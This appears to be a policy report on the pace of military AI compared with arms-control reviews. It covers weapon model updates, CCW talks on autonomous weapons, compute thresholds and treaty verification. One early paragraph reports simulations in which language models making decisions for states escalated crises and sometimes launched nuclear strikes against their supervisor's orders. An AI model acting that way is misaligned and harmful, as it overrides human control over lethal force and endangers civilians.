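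A review applies to the weapon that the testers examined. If engineers later replace the model inside it, the test results may no longer describe how the weapon behaves, even if the new model is better overall.

Suppose a weapon's first model correctly identifies 950 of 1,000 test vehicles, and its replacement identifies 970. If the test set includes 50 ambulances, the first model might mistake 2 of them for military trucks and the replacement might mistake 10. An official who saw only the overall score would approve the replacement, even though the weapon would then be five times as likely to attack an ambulance.

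Newer models are not reliably more cautious than older ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulated crises in which language models made decisions for states. All five models in early experiments tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. A later study of twelve more recent models found that stronger reasoning did not remove the danger, and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's orders. These simulations are very different from fielded weapons, but they are a good reason to test a replacement model even when it is more capable.

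Directive 3000.09 addresses part of this problem by requiring a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance because it has continued to learn, to show that it has kept its safety features. The counter-drone memorandum has a looser rule, which bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to the official release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*.

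That rule makes sense for a new bracket or battery, whose effect an engineer can usually predict. With a new model, officials may have to run the tests to find out whether the change has created a risk, and by then they have done much of the work the rule was supposed to save.

Testers also need to know when a model has changed. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should prevent a supplier from quietly swapping one model for another. Since September, Pentagon software teams have had to record the models and versions they use to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar record for models inside weapons would at least show which version the testers had approved.

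The evidence on the other safeguard, monitoring after fielding, is less reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and the officials may not have settled the question yet because some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

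A routine software update after an arms inspection could change how a weapon chooses its targets, so inspectors could not assume that a state that made such a change was cheating.

### Which military uses move at software speed?

Office assistants come closest to a 30-day delay. Once a supplier has approval, replacing one model with another requires no new equipment and little retraining, so a delay that short is at least plausible.

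Decision-support software could move nearly as fast, and it has far more influence on the use of force. Hegseth's January strategy included a project to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", with a first demonstration due within six months. On 25 June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of such agents, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The announcement does not establish that commanders are using the network. The department says people will make every targeting decision.

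Software of this kind can run on computers that headquarters already have, and it can avoid the senior review in Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems. The main delays will likely come from connecting it to secret data and changing how staffs work. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, 19 months after the previous revision, and a spokesperson described the process as taking several years. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An agent that OpenAI or Google can improve every two months will therefore go through many versions under one edition of the doctrine.

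New autonomous vehicles and weapons take much longer to reach military use, even when leaders are in a hurry. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Under the project, the Army plans to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and artillery by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That fiscal year ends in September 2028, about two years after the order. The project's leaders want the forces to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat, but their October letter gave no start date for operational testing, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* noted. An internal memo has since set earlier deadlines for organising the command,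 according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

These are planned dates, which military programmes often miss. Even if the Army keeps to its schedule, the vehicles will arrive at about the time that the CCW's experts are due to report. The first fielding of a large autonomous weapon is therefore slow enough for diplomats to anticipate. Later changes may be too fast for that, because the January strategy requires programme managers to design AI systems with parts that other companies can replace "at commercial velocity". If the managers succeed, a vehicle already in service could receive a new model every few weeks.

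## How long do arms-control reviews take?

The parties to the main arms-control treaties usually review them every five years, and their most recent reviews have mostly ended without an agreed assessment. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without starting formal treaty negotiations. If they meet their 2028 deadline and adopt a binding protocol that year, it will probably not apply to any state until mid-2031 or later.

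### How often do states review these treaties?

| Treaty | Legal basis for reviews | Interval | Last review conference and result | Next one due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Article VIII(3) | Five years | Eleventh, April–May 2026: no consensus document | 2031 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Article XII for the first review, decisions of the parties for the rest | At most five years | Ninth, November–December 2022: a new working group, but no article-by-article assessment | By the end of 2027 |
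| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Article VIII(22) | Five years | Fifth, May 2023: no consensus document | 2028 |
| CCW, 1980 | Article 8 and a decision of the first review conference | Five years in practice | Seventh, November 2026: a new mandate on autonomous weapons | 2031, if the parties keep to the interval |

The CCW's parties adopted the five-year interval to make reviews more frequent. Under the convention's original text, any party could ask for a conference if ten years had passed without one. The first review conference, which ended in 1996, agreed that later ones should come "more frequently" and that states should consider meeting every five years, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). That wording also allows them to meet every two years.

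The interval between NPT review conferences has varied too. The pandemic delayed the tenth conference from 2020 to 2022, and the parties then shortened the next cycle so the eleventh could meet in 2026, according to the United Nations. The last two intervals were therefore about seven years and just under four.

### What can a review conference change?

The parties try to end each review conference with an agreed final document. They can use it to record a shared interpretation, promise further steps or set up a working group, but not to rewrite the treaty. The parties have never amended the NPT. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of them, including all five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

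If a conference fails, the treaty stays in force, along with whatever the parties promised at earlier conferences. But they lose the chance to add to those promises, usually for another five years.

The CCW is a framework convention, so its parties can add new protocols, each covering a type of weapon. They adopted the protocol on blinding lasers at their first review conference. But Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they agreed one on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Løvold covers the talks in a newsletter and clearly favours a treaty on autonomous weapons.

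States also meet between review conferences, though often to little effect. The NPT's preparatory committee held three sessions between July 2023 and May 2025. It settled the agenda, the venue and the chairs for the 2026 conference, but could not agree on any recommendations. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028, at least a year and a half after the 2026 conference failed.

The CCW's parties meet every year. Their 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted a report and set the dates for 2026.

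The Chemical Weapons Convention has better procedures. Its parties hold an annual conference that can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and they can change the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals without every state ratifying the change. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The review conference that November ended without a consensus document, but the parties added Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

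That took 27 months from the attack, longer than a software update takes but less than half a review cycle. A treaty on AI could use a similar procedure for technical details if its drafters put them in a list that states can change easily.

### Why did the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference fail?

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On the last day the conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that they had not reached consensus on the final document and did not put it forward for adoption. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed to agree on one. The parties last agreed on a full final document in 2010, so by the next conference in 2031 they will have gone 21 years without one.

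The most important dispute was over paragraph 15 of the final draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

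Viet circulated a first draft early to leave enough time for bargaining. Over five versions it shrank from 13 pages to 8. In the last round the drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and another on safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, apparently because Russia objected. Some European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy about the cuts, and the document failed anyway.

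The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The final draft included a call for "constructive dialogue" instead of urgent arms-control talks. It would also have made a modest change to the review process by scheduling structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports at the next conference, but the whole draft failed.

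Flatoff and Kimball do not mention AI in their account of the drafts or disputes. If AI was in the drafts, it evidently did not divide the conference. The two earlier failures also came from regional conflicts. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

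More frequent conferences might have helped a little, because one could have taken place at a calmer time. But the diplomats in New York had four weeks and an early draft, and another month would hardly have settled the argument between Iran and the United States.

### Autonomous weapons, from 2013 to 2023

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He urged states to stop testing, producing and using such weapons until they agreed on international rules. The CCW's parties took up the subject that November. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each lasting a week or less.

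The parties set up the formal group of governmental experts in December 2016, and it was due to hold its first meeting in August 2017. The UN cancelled that session because several states had not paid their contributions, so the group started work in November.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the experts had drafted. One affirms that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and another that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

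Early in the talks, states were already arguing over single words. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reported that delegates at one session worked until 3 a.m. on the last day and agreed only on a minimal text. It blamed Russia and the United States, which had objected to references to human control.

The experts next had to prepare a report for the review conference of December 2021. They failed to agree on one, and the chair issued a summary under his own authority (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, 2021). The review conference kept the group going, with a new instruction to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

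In 2023, fourteen states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete "Draft Protocol on Autonomous Weapon Systems (Protocol VI)" before all parties had agreed to negotiate a treaty (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). Drafting a text therefore took far less time than getting every party to agree to negotiate one.

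### The three-year mandate

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the experts their first mandate longer than two years. According to a CCW report, the experts were to draw up the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". They could therefore discuss what the rules should cover, but could not commit anyone to making them binding.

*2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says the group was to meet for ten days a year and adopt its report by consensus. A three-year mandate therefore allowed thirty days of formal meetings, or six working weeks. Delegates also consulted informally between sessions, but the group could clearly have met for more days.

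The parties had asked the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group needed eight more months. In a UN transcript of the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the chair tells delegates that their time has "effectively run its course".

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked under the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The rule lets states make concessions without fear that others will keep those concessions and refuse the rest of the bargain. It also lets a state with one objection hold up the entire text, including parts it has accepted.

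The draft elements covered how to describe an autonomous weapon, how existing law applies to it, what to prohibit or regulate, how to conduct legal reviews, and who is accountable. In March 2026 the US delegation objected to the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Several delegations thought this wording was too weak.

In September the experts adopted a report on elements of an instrument, the first agreed report on the subject that they had delivered to a review conference. Reaching agreement meant weakening the text. Løvold describes it as heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

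### What did the General Assembly vote for?

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so its decisions show more clearly how many states support an idea, but it cannot make binding rules on autonomous weapons or change the CCW's procedures. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the resolution would undermine the CCW's expert group. In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to informal consultations in New York in 2025.

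On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems."

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

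The vote totals barely changed, but only Belarus and Russia voted against both resolutions. The United States had voted for the first one. Its later vote does not necessarily mean it changed its mind, because the 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report, which a government could support while still opposing negotiations.

The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. These included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half.

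### What did the CCW's parties decide in November 2026?

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, Khaama Press reported. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

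Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. A majority backed a binding protocol early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.

The last stage took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of it. By his telling, supporters of a treaty gave ground several times on Friday and overnight:

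- On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It then became simply a "protocol".
- The next version was an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". Negotiators later dropped the presumption.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
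- By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorised any agreement to negotiate. The claim could have been true, a bargaining tactic, or both.

The experts have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold quotes the adopted task, and they must also recommend its legal form. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, expects them to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

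The choice of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Under the 2021 mandate, the experts already had to "elaborate, by consensus", but the object was "possible measures". In 2026 it became "an instrument". The Swiss foreign ministry therefore has a reasonable case for calling the new mandate a step forward and describing the work as "drafting". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement.

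The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" and "protocol" probably matters more, because the mandate allows the experts to produce a binding protocol, voluntary guidelines or a mixture of the two. They could also fail to agree on anything. Even if they recommend a protocol by consensus, the CCW's parties must also adopt it by consensus, so a state that opposes binding rules will have at least two more opportunities to block them.

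Anews reported that procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this because conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. The parties had waited five years for the review conference.

### Who wanted what?

Russia opposed any negotiations and has preferred open-ended discussions. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and has favoured voluntary guidelines. Løvold presents the outcome as a victory for both, but in his account of the final hours, only Russia refused the word "negotiate". Israel was a third opponent, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

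Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding agreement. They differed mainly over the deadline and how strong the rules should be. Norway had asked in October for a mandate covering prohibitions and regulations, while Egypt stressed a fixed end date. Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

The ICRC wants a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It regretted the "missed" opportunity in November and urged states to act on the October vote. Nakamitsu was more positive, calling the mandate a "significant achievement" that left a binding agreement possible. The two descriptions are compatible because the parties kept the option of a treaty without committing to one.

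### When could a binding protocol take effect?

Under Article 5 of the CCW, a new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified the UN that they accept it. The earlier agreements each took between two and a half and just over three years.

| Agreement | Adopted | Entered into force | Wait, to the nearest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convention and its first three protocols | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 3 years 2 months |
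| Protocol IV, on blinding lasers | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 2 years 10 months |
| Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 2 years 7 months |
| Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | 2 years 11 months |

A protocol on autonomous weapons adopted at the end of November 2028 would enter into force at the end of May 2029 if twenty states accepted it the same day. That six-month wait is the legal minimum, and no CCW protocol has come close to it. The 2028 protocol would enter into force at the end of June 2031 at the fastest pace in the table and at the end of January 2032 at the slowest.

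This estimate assumes that the experts finish on time and recommend a binding protocol, and that no party blocks it. It also assumes that the parties adopt the protocol at their annual meeting in 2028, as they did with Protocol V at an earlier annual meeting, instead of leaving it to the review conference due in 2031. If they waited for a conference in November 2031, the same arithmetic would give a date between June 2034 and January 2035.

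Ratification could go faster this time. More than 70 states have already said they are ready to negotiate, and only 20 need to accept the result. A small group of states could save perhaps a year or more by preparing their legislation while the experts are still drafting the text.

June 2031 is about four years and seven months after the November decision. If OpenAI kept releasing record-setting models every 52 days, its recent average, it would release about 32 more in that time. Nobody can forecast release dates that far ahead, but even at half that pace the company would release about 16.

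Once in force, the protocol would bind only the states that had accepted it. The United States accepted the blinding-laser protocol in January 2009, more than thirteen years after the CCW's parties adopted it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore apply among its supporters for years before it bound the United States or Russia, and either country might never join.

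## What fails when review is slower than the technology?

An arms-control rule can stop working between reviews in four ways. Its definitions may no longer fit what developers build, its numerical limits may no longer track what AI systems can do, inspectors' methods may fall behind the activity they have to check, and a state that discovers a rival's secret breach may have too little time to respond. Limits on computing power can fail in all four ways. A rule that requires human control over weapons is more durable because it has no numerical limit that can become outdated, but its wording and inspection methods still can.

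### How much can change between reviews?

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to the two doubling times that researchers most often give for METR's time horizons, which are about four months on recent measurements and seven months over the longer record.

| Doubling time | Growth over a two-year mandate | Growth over a five-year review cycle |
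|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 7 months | about 11-fold | about 380-fold |

The faster rate produces six times as much growth as the slower one over two years, and 86 times as much over five.

If horizons start at 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May, the leading model after two years could handle tasks that take a person one to six months of full-time work. After five years, the range would be three to about 260 working years. That range is too wide to be of much use to a treaty's drafters, and nobody could build a test around a 260-year task. The two-year forecast is more useful. Even if the slower trend continues, horizons will grow about elevenfold before the CCW's experts report in 2028.

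Time horizons measure performance on software tasks, though. A model that can finish a longer programming job does not give a drone more range or a better camera, so an elevenfold increase in time horizon does not imply an elevenfold increase in military strength.

### Definitions that stop fitting

Most rules on advanced AI regulate the trained model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared these rules with the UK's emerging code of practice and found that none of them imposes a duty tied to computation after training.

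That made sense when one long training run largely settled what a model could do. Developers now add substantial capability after training. They can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by adding tools and other software, known as scaffolding. They also compress a large model's abilities into a small one that runs on consumer hardware.

Ansari therefore distinguishes the company that trains a model from the company that runs it, the people who use it, and anyone who trains it further or builds scaffolding around it. A rule written only for the company that trained the model places no duty on the others, even if one of them added the dangerous ability.

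The European threshold went through such a change before regulators could enforce it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates the threshold to 2023 and reports that the rules on general-purpose models would become enforceable in August 2026. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, after the drafters had chosen training computation as their measure and almost two years before enforcement could begin.

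### Numbers that stop tracking capability

A numerical limit can fail even if the definition around it still fits. Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so they need less computation to reach the same capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and a common estimate is that the computation needed falls threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

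Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F*:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

*k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. The rate at which *b* had risen was then calculated from the leading models. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

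The weak point is *k*, because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The estimated gains were fourfold a year for one family, fivefold for another and twentyfold for the third. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after two years | After five years |
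|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3-fold | 1/9 | 1/243 |
| 6-fold | 1/36 | 1/7,776 |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 1/2,500 | about 1/313 million |

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^22 in five years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that greater efficiency changes the relationship between computation and capability, so a developer can obey a compute limit and still produce what the limit was supposed to prevent. Better inspection would not fix this, because the developer is complying with the limit.

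Other estimates go higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold or 16-fold, depending on how the data are combined. Its author expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with a range of 2 to 200.

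There are good reasons not to compound any of these rates for five years. At tenfold a year, developers would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The Epoch AI piece argues that this is hard to believe because the two models' designs are not that different. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some improvements help only in very large training runs. In one comparison, the Transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who stays far below the threshold may therefore gain less than average from new methods.

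Some of the gain also depends on someone else having already trained a large model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. A threshold might therefore catch the first company to reach a new capability but miss most of those that copy it later.

A treaty might also slow the erosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting computation may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. The rates in the table come from years when companies faced no such restriction.

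Europe's threshold also risks covering too many models. Training runs have grown, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in April, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. But no single number can exempt ordinary large models and still cover dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. If the EU raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, and training efficiency tripled each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The new threshold would then miss a model that the old one would have caught.

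The European Commission can change the number on its own, without new legislation. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 but had still not committed to one by April 2026. The power to revise a limit quickly evidently does not guarantee a quick revision, and the CCW's parties lack that power.

### Computation spent after training

A model also uses computation each time it answers a question, and a developer can increase that amount without retraining the model. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The extra attempts add no training computation, so a threshold that counts only training computation does not reflect the difference.

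Letting a model make repeated attempts or reason for longer could greatly reduce the training computation a capability requires. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass. With enough attempts or reasoning, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as much, might reach it.

Extra attempts at a problem help only if someone can tell which one is right. That is easy for a program with tests and much harder for a military plan. Many current methods also stop benefiting from more computation after a certain point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it.

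Regulators could also try to count the computation used to run a model, but nobody knows on release day how much that will be, because one customer may run it for a minute and another for a month. Regulators may find it easier to locate the equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if a dangerous capability takes a great deal of computation to run, it may be feasible only on large clusters of chips that inspectors already monitor.

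### Inspectors who fall behind

As training becomes more efficient, it also needs fewer chips, which makes it harder for inspectors to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If efficiency tripled each year, training the same model two years later would take only about 1,000. A treaty that sent inspectors to every site with more than 5,000 chips would cover the first training run and miss the second. The parties could lower the limit, but they would have to open many more sites to inspection, including some that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

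A developer might also split a training run across several clusters, each small enough to escape inspection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled opponent could perhaps evade the providers' checks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so the analysis focuses on how they could lose that option.

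For scheduling reviews, the most useful part of that analysis is its rating of how easily governments could undo each loss. Barnett considers a defeat of chip monitoring reversible, the spread of chips to hidden sites difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A late review can still order better sensors, but it cannot take back an efficient training method that researchers already know.

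The end of training matters even more, because a trained model is easy to run and copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a state deleted an illegal model, it could hardly prove that no copy survived. Daley concludes that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

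Nuclear arms control has faced similar trouble. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could be used for spying. The treaty that states signed later that year left out underground tests. The lack of reliable detection technology therefore limited what the treaty covered from the start, before any review.

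The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more mixed. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, report that the parties sidelined new detection and verification tools at their 2025 preparatory meeting. One candidate is an antineutrino detector, which could reveal a change in a reactor's power or fuel, or an undeclared reactor. But the IAEA had already begun using machine learning to analyse open sources and large data sets without waiting for a review conference, though many of its projects are at an early stage. The new tools got less attention and perhaps less money because review was slow, but inspectors were still able to update their methods.

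### The bargain in Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much time a state has to answer a breach and whether that time lasts. In Gan's model, a leader and a rival six months behind agree to stop improving their frontier AI models. The main inspiration is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

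Each country's payoff depends on what both do. Gan, an economist, sets the value of surviving at 1 and the value of controlling the technology at 4. If both countries pause or both race, they share control equally, so each stands to gain 3. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all the gains is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

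| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. Without monitoring, though, each does better by racing, with a payoff of 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other races. So both race and get 1.0 each.

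Monitoring can change that. Let *m* be the rate at which monitors would detect a cheating country, in findings per month. Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring in advance. If monitors detect cheating within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because that country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

The chance of cheating for *w* months without a finding is *e*^(−*mw*). To deter cheating, the monitoring must make the gamble worth no more than the pause:

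$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

This simplifies to *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and taking logarithms gives *mw* ≥ 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

The countries must also be willing to pay. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so each will accept monitoring only if 27*m* is no more than 1.5. That limits *m* to 0.0556 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if

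$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}$$

Below this critical window, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

This is a low standard of safety. The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating a poor bet on average, but a country that cheated anyway would have only a 32% chance of being caught in time.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A government that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has far more capacity to close the same gap than one that starts early.

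At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has less left to learn as the gap narrows. The table shows how the follower's catch-up time shrinks. That time determines the leader's chance to respond.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating | What is left of the 2.5 payoff | Better than a race (1.0)? |
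|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has cheated and their capability gap has not changed since they signed. A first review after two years would come about five months too late to save the agreement, and one after five years would be almost three and a half years too late.

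The date moves a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
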